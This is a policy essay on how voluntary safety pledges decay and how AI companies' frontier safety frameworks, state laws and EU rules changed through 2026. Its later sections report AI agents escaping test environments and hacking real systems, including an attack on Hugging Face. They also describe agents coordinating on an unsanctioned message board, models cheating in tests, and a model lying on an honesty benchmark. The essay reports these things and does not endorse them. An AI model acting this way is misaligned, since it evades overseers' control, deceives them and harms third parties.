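Case studies may mislead if researchers choose unusual programs. The RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) instead assessed 161 voluntary schemes from Britain and other countries. The RSPB is a British bird conservation charity that campaigns for environmental regulation, so its scoring deserves scrutiny.

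The reviewers scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how many firms joined. They averaged the three scores and also multiplied them, because a scheme with demanding targets will achieve little if hardly any firms join. A scheme that scored 1, 1 and 0 would average 0.67 but have a product of zero.

By this method, 82% of schemes did poorly on at least one measure. Schemes did better when they ran alongside other policies, such as taxes or regulations, or faced a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34% earned at least a medium score on everything the reviewers could assess, compared with 8% of the rest.

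The gap is large, but it does not measure the effect of the threat of regulation alone. The stronger group includes schemes supported by taxes or existing rules, and the weaker group includes schemes for which the reviewers lacked information about such support. Schemes with legal backing may also have differed in other ways, such as being in industries that were easier to regulate.

Missing data also affect the scores. The reviewers could assess fewer than 20% of schemes on all three measures, and a scheme assessed on fewer measures has fewer tests to pass. If a scheme had a 50% chance of passing each test independently, it would have a 50% chance of passing overall if assessed only on participation, but a 12.5% chance if assessed on all three measures. The comparison between 34% and 8% is therefore reliable only if the two groups were about equally well documented.

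The reviewers also had to judge whether each target was ambitious, and the RSPB has an interest in showing that voluntary schemes fall short. Three outside academics reviewed a draft, and the charity acknowledges that for most schemes it could not tell whether they had changed conduct. The review supports combining voluntary pledges with law, but it gives each scheme a single overall score, so it does not show whether the combination slows the pledges' decline.

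### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The evidence of lasting restraint is strongest for mandatory reporting by each plant or company, combined with laws that remain in force. The 33/50 data support this combination, but they cannot separate the effect of public reporting from that of other pollution rules. Regular inspections have the next strongest evidence. Short and Toffel link them to companies keeping their promises, but their evidence does not cover what happens after political interest fades.

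Rules that lock in a completed pledge or set a minimum for it have a clear advantage in principle because they make dilution illegal. The evidence from PFOA and children's privacy fits this, but each is a single case without a good comparison group. The evidence is weaker still for deception law, which stopped Toysmart's sale but which a company can often avoid by changing its promise in time.

A national metric without consequences for individual companies has the weakest record. Britain's surveys detected a stall in salt reduction but did not prevent it. The government then scheduled the next survey for late 2026, about seven years after the last.

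## How AI companies' safety commitments changed after 2025 began

AI companies made their main safety promises in 2023 and 2024, while the US government was considering rules for the most powerful models. Federal pressure eased in January 2025 and partly returned in autumn 2026, much as it had for online privacy two decades earlier. But the promise to stop work on a dangerous model differs from the privacy pledges because it requires no sacrifice until a company is about to build such a model. Companies may therefore find this promise harder to keep as their models improve, whatever lawmakers do.

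### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

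Binding rules were already expected. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

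At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. These are policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks.

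### How federal pressure eased and partly returned

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Companies may have taken the threat of federal rules less seriously earlier, after the November 2024 election. Nobody canceled the White House commitments, but the administration that negotiated them had left office.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain traction at the federal level. On March 20 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies. Some pressure remained because California,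 New York and the European Union passed laws requiring safety frameworks.

Federal pressure began to return after models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments that summer and in some cases hacked real systems. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they did.

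### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues presented the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and searched each company's public documents up to December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

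OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The average score was a little over 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right. No company met more than two of the three indicators, so even if the other five had all met two, the average would be only 21%.

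Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The best result, 92% for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that don't make such models got full marks.

A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defenses against theft. High scores are also limited evidence, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was undermining the commitment in other ways, and they could not tell which steps it would have taken without the commitment.

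The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Late joiners also did the least in Climate Challenge. But some of the later AI signers mostly do not develop their own models, so parts of the pledge hardly applied to them.

The search ended in December 2024, so the scores describe the companies just before federal pressure eased. They are a useful baseline but cannot show whether conduct got worse afterward. The clearest evidence for the period since is in the companies' frameworks, because outsiders can compare the old and new texts.

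### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under its if-then rules, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause.

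Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people with basic technical training from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its models became a recommendation for the industry.

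Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, and both depend on rivals. It will delay if it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

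In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the old promise's escape clause through earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any rival that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them.

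### Stricter and looser clauses in the same policy

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of version 3.4, shows that the company loosened some clauses and tightened others both before and after the rewrite:

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
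| May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | | More power for the trust that helps oversee the company |
| July 2026 | Fewer employees must see the full risk reports; narrower threshold for AI research | Public notice whenever the company redacts a risk report |

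The timing of the May 2025 change looks convenient because Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month. The company argued that these dangers did not require protection against insiders. It justified testing less often by saying that a three-month schedule had forced its staff to rush.

The risk reports are the biggest addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it is going ahead with them. Williams and Freund know of no other leading AI company that does this in a structured way. They were unhappy with the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because of these reports.

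Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to lower them just because it cannot meet them.

So far Anthropic has acted on these newer promises. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it met a goal it had set itself for January 2027. It had built an automated system to find ways around the safeguards on its models, and Anthropic itself judged that the system matched or beat the outside researchers it pays to do this.

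### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, three months after federal pressure eased. A new clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had broadened its similar clause six months earlier, before the change of government.

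A dispute in February 2026 concerned how OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. But it said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators who examined the wording did not find it ambiguous.

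Google revised its framework in February 2025 and said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it widened the framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson first said the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public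 used that model for a week before Google published an evaluation of it.

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, and promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. By July 2026, outside reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had retreated from such promises.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to reviewers who graded AI companies for a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the seven reviewers, who included university professors, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information.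 Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute's position matters because grades involve judgment, and Axios notes that its panel included prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. But anyone can check whether a published promise has changed, and Anthropic openly says it no longer makes the old one. However, "weakened or eliminated" covers quite different changes, from OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases to Anthropic's removal of its general promise. The overall grades also measure more than promises to pause, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition.

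### xAI and its honesty limit

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, kept its rule but released a model that broke it. Its February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The fuller version came in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. It said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models are honest.

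One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, since such models often act with less supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls within the limit only if it measures lying.)

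Because this numerical limit was public, outsiders spotted the breach within days, but the limit did not stop the release. Grok 4.1's single score, just under the limit, does not show whether the limit later influenced xAI's work or whether the company stopped improving the model's honesty once it passed.

xAI's case is also poor evidence that a promise decayed when federal pressure faded. The company wrote the limit after January 2025 and exceeded it almost immediately, so the promise never had a period of working.

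### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its safety commitments: it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the requirements at higher levels. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

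Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it by arguing that fixed promises can tie a company to the wrong measures because nobody can predict how AI will develop. The old policy also gave staff a reason to understate the danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. That would have set the company back a great deal and, in Karnofsky's view, done little for the public. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but wanted to remove it.

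Critics focused on what people had understood the policy to mean. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a skeptic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company.

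The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

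Anthropic therefore did not violate its policy by changing it. But a promise that a company may rewrite whenever it becomes burdensome offers little protection, and people who trusted Anthropic's assurances had reason to feel misled. Williams and Freund add that other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adopting similar risk reports.

### Four explanations for the changes

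Companies may have changed their promises because the threat of regulation faded, because rivals were pressing them, because they had learned more about the risks, or because their models were getting close to the thresholds. These causes can work together, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | When promises should change | Which clauses should change |
|---|---|---|
| Fading threat | Soon after January 2025, with some recovery in autumn 2026 | Costly promises of every kind, including costly disclosure |
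| Competition | When rivals catch up or skip safeguards | Promises that slow a company down, rewritten to depend on rivals |
| Better knowledge | After new test results or incidents | Thresholds and tests, some becoming looser and some stricter |
| Thresholds within reach | Shortly before a model would trigger an expensive duty | Duties about to fall due, but not those already met |

The timing of these changes only loosely matches the fading threat of federal regulation. OpenAI and Google made their promises more dependent on what rivals do within three months of January 2025, but Google's revision also came just before the Seoul deadline, when it had reason to update its framework anyway. Anthropic broadened its escape clause while Biden was still president, though two weeks after California's governor had vetoed a bill on frontier models. It adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, four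 months after federal pressure eased. Nine months after adopting them, it dropped its promise to pause.

Companies also disclosed more, which the fading threat of regulation would not explain by itself. Gallagher cites an international report that found 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The state and European laws may be part of the reason.

The explanation that models were nearing the thresholds fits Anthropic's changes better. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes on February 10, 2026, that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It published its rewritten policy two weeks later. The company kept the safeguards it had already paid for and dropped its promise to meet the next, much more expensive level. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the highest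 thresholds within two years.

A company might drop such a promise even if the threat of regulation never changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and that breaking or withdrawing the promise would cost it $2 billion in lost trust and new regulation. If there is a 5% chance that the company will have to pause, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million and is worth keeping. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion cost of withdrawing the promise, so the company would do better to withdraw it.

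Competition explains the form of the new clauses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do, which would make little sense if they had simply learned that the risks were lower. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. But Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead.

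Better knowledge explains many of the smaller edits. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials did not clearly show that the risk was high, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. The company has also redefined its threshold for AI research several times because earlier wordings were unclear. This uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite a test but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, since a cautious company could also respond by pausing sooner.

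The loss of federal interest may still have mattered, though not in the way the theory of forestalling regulation suggests. Anthropic says it wanted governments to act because a law would have bound its rivals too. Without a federal law, it faced the prospect of pausing alone. If this account is sincere, fading political interest made competition a bigger problem for the company. Outsiders cannot easily test its sincerity, since a company relieved to escape regulation could offer the same explanation.

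Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year before the rewrite and did not think the lack of regulation was new. The push began around early 2025, just after federal pressure eased but also just after Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time, so the timing does not show whether the eased pressure prompted it.

### The delay of November 2026

If companies showed less restraint because the threat of regulation weakened, they should show more when it strengthens. On November 30, 2026, as pressure was returning, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had voluntarily slowed down. The essay followed one in September that had called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

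Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the delay as very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one model. Amodei asked for a law that would let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

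The timing fits a revived threat of regulation, but other things had changed too. The models were more powerful, and several had escaped their test environments over the summer, although Amodei wrote that no incident at Anthropic had prompted the training delay. The company had also just raised more than $81 billion in its first public share sale. The day before, critics had published a statement on the risks it was taking, which gained more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

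The delay counts against the claim that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped its promise. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant disadvantage to itself. Six weeks is a real setback in a close race, but it is short compared with the pause of years that Karnofsky thought might have been needed to meet the old policy's highest security standards.

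## Which safeguards against decay AI commitments now have

Anthropic chose to delay its training run in November 2026 and can choose differently next time. In other industries, pledges held up better when existing laws backed them, when independent outsiders checked results, or when published figures showed which firms were slipping. By December 2026, AI companies faced several new laws and a growing number of outside tests, but they published few safety figures that anyone could compare across companies or years.

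### A legal duty to follow one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework and to review it at least once a year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

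A company that breaks its own framework can owe a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance and requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue.

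New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A release like Google's February 2026 "Deep Think" update could raise the question of what counts as a substantial modification.

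New York also created an office to oversee the law and gave it the power to write rules, which could let the state fill in details without passing another law (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But before the act was final, lawmakers weakened it by dropping third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowering the fines, though they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

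### How a company can lawfully weaken its framework

Both states let companies write the rules they must then follow. xAI's limit on how often its models may lie shows how much freedom this leaves them.

Suppose a company put the same limit, a 50% rate of lying on an honesty test, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, and then trained a model that lied 72% of the time. If it released the model, it would break its own framework and could owe a penalty. But it could release the model lawfully if it first raised the limit to 75%. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. The public might not learn of the new limit until the model was already in use.

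SB 53 therefore lets the public see when a company weakens its commitments, but it doesn't forbid the company from doing so. The children's privacy programs had stronger protection, because the FTC had to approve their terms.

A company can also promise less in the legally binding document from the start. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher reports that the framework sets out levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing its legal obligations.

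Keeping two documents may have a legitimate purpose. If every ambitious goal exposed a company to fines, its lawyers would probably advise it to set fewer such goals. Gallagher also cites the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a possible strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason to let a company lower its own standard without anybody's approval.

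The penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Even a clear breach may be hard to prove. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model, so the attorney general would have to take the company to court afterwards.

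### What the European rules add

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale accidents, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

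A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must adopt a safety framework, send it to the European Commission, and record how and why they change it. They also agree not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable, though each company helps define "unacceptable". This commitment resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy.

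Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This gives Europe a remedy that California lacks. Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework and follows the new version complies with the law. In Europe, the Commission could argue that the weakened framework no longer reduces systemic risks enough. The Commission would still have to win that argument against a company that understands its own models much better than the Commission's officials do.

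The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

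The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the strongest legal powers over AI companies do not apply to models during testing, when several have already caused trouble.

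### Attempts to override state laws

State laws can support a pledge only while they remain in force, and the Trump administration has tried to override them. A proposed 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025. The Federal Communications Commission then suggested it might use its own powers to preempt them. Twenty-four attorneys general objected that December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

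On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration also asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt them.

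States continued to regulate AI. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 modeled on California's and New York's (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California passed two more laws in September and proposed much stricter rules in November.

A federal AI law could impose a light national duty and cancel stronger state ones, as the 1965 cigarette labeling law did, or it could raise the standard everywhere. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), but a company that supports federal rules in general may still want lenient ones.

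### California's suit against OpenAI

The first major test of whether AI safety promises can be legally enforced relies on laws much older than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state sued under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

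SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement did not cover the attack because the models were still in internal testing, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, although it had opposed SB 53 before the bill passed.

California's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company had promised. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that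 OpenAI broke its internal policies.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says that since the attack it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the company's assurances were misleading.

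California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each entity for every misled customer, and there were a million such customers, the penalties would total $5 billion.

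A court order could matter more than the money. The state wants the court to require OpenAI to change how it develops models, and OpenAI could not rewrite such an order the way it can rewrite its framework. However, if the state wins, other companies might also say less about safety, since vague assurances are harder to prove false.

As a condition of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that an internal committee would review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article. This binding agreement keeps OpenAI from abolishing the committee on its own, but it did not prevent the July attack.

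### Who tests AI models

Much of the outside testing of AI models depends on companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

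The institute's testing is in some ways better than the chemical industry's audits. The institute measured what the models could do, rather than whether OpenAI had a procedure for finding out. The British government pays for the work, so the institute does not need OpenAI as a client, and it published a result that a company might have preferred to keep private. But the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

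METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also publishes findings that can embarrass a company. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before and during the Hugging Face attack. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models. An evaluator that needs this access may hesitate to offend the companies that provide it.

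Legal powers do not guarantee access either. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

Anthropic has promised limited outside review. Under version 3.0 of its policy, an independent reviewer must examine a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A third party also checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to use them.

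### What state audits would check

States have started to require or regulate audits. Illinois now requires major frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. The register is not required until January 1, 2029.

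California defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This sounds much like Responsible Care's audits of management systems, which had no discernible effect on members' pollution. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic's compliance framework would probably pass an audit because it requires so little.

The Gujarat experiment, in which plants neither chose nor paid their auditors, suggests that registration alone may not make AI auditors strict if AI companies choose and pay them.

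Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial auditing, in which companies do not write the accounting standards that auditors apply to them. The AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to develop ways of achieving them.

Hadfield also advised on California's November 2026 proposals. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent tests while companies train, develop and deploy models. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. These rules would close much of the gap in SB 53 because a company could no longer lower the standard by editing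 its framework. But they are still recommendations, and companies may lobby to soften them before lawmakers act.

### Which safety figures outsiders can compare

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing one of the few sets of safety figures that allow direct comparisons between companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) includes how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios:

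| Model | Company | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures cover individual models, which is an advantage over Britain's national salt surveys. A company average could hide large differences between models, since one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other. But the tracker is new, and nobody is required to maintain it. Companies made their existing promises before it appeared, so a high cheating rate does not by itself break any of them.

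The OpenAI model that cheated least also broke into the UK institute's hardest network every time. A model can score well on one kind of safety test and still be dangerous in other ways.

Incident reports might provide a more useful figure, but companies currently decide which incidents to disclose. California says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators and publicly disclosed 27, at most a third of them. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more and could appear less safe than a careless rival.

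SB 53 will help only a little. From January 2027, a state office must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but the report will combine and anonymize them, so readers will not be able to tell which company had the most. The salt surveys had the same weakness. An event like the Hugging Face attack might not appear at all unless the legislature broadens the definition of a serious incident.

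Companies do not publish regular figures on many other promises. Outsiders cannot easily measure how well a company protects its model weights, how much risk information it shares with governments, or how close it has come to pausing. Publishing detailed figures on some of these could help attackers, but a company could still let an outside tester try to steal a model and publish only whether the attempt succeeded.

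### Why AI has no equivalent of measured emissions

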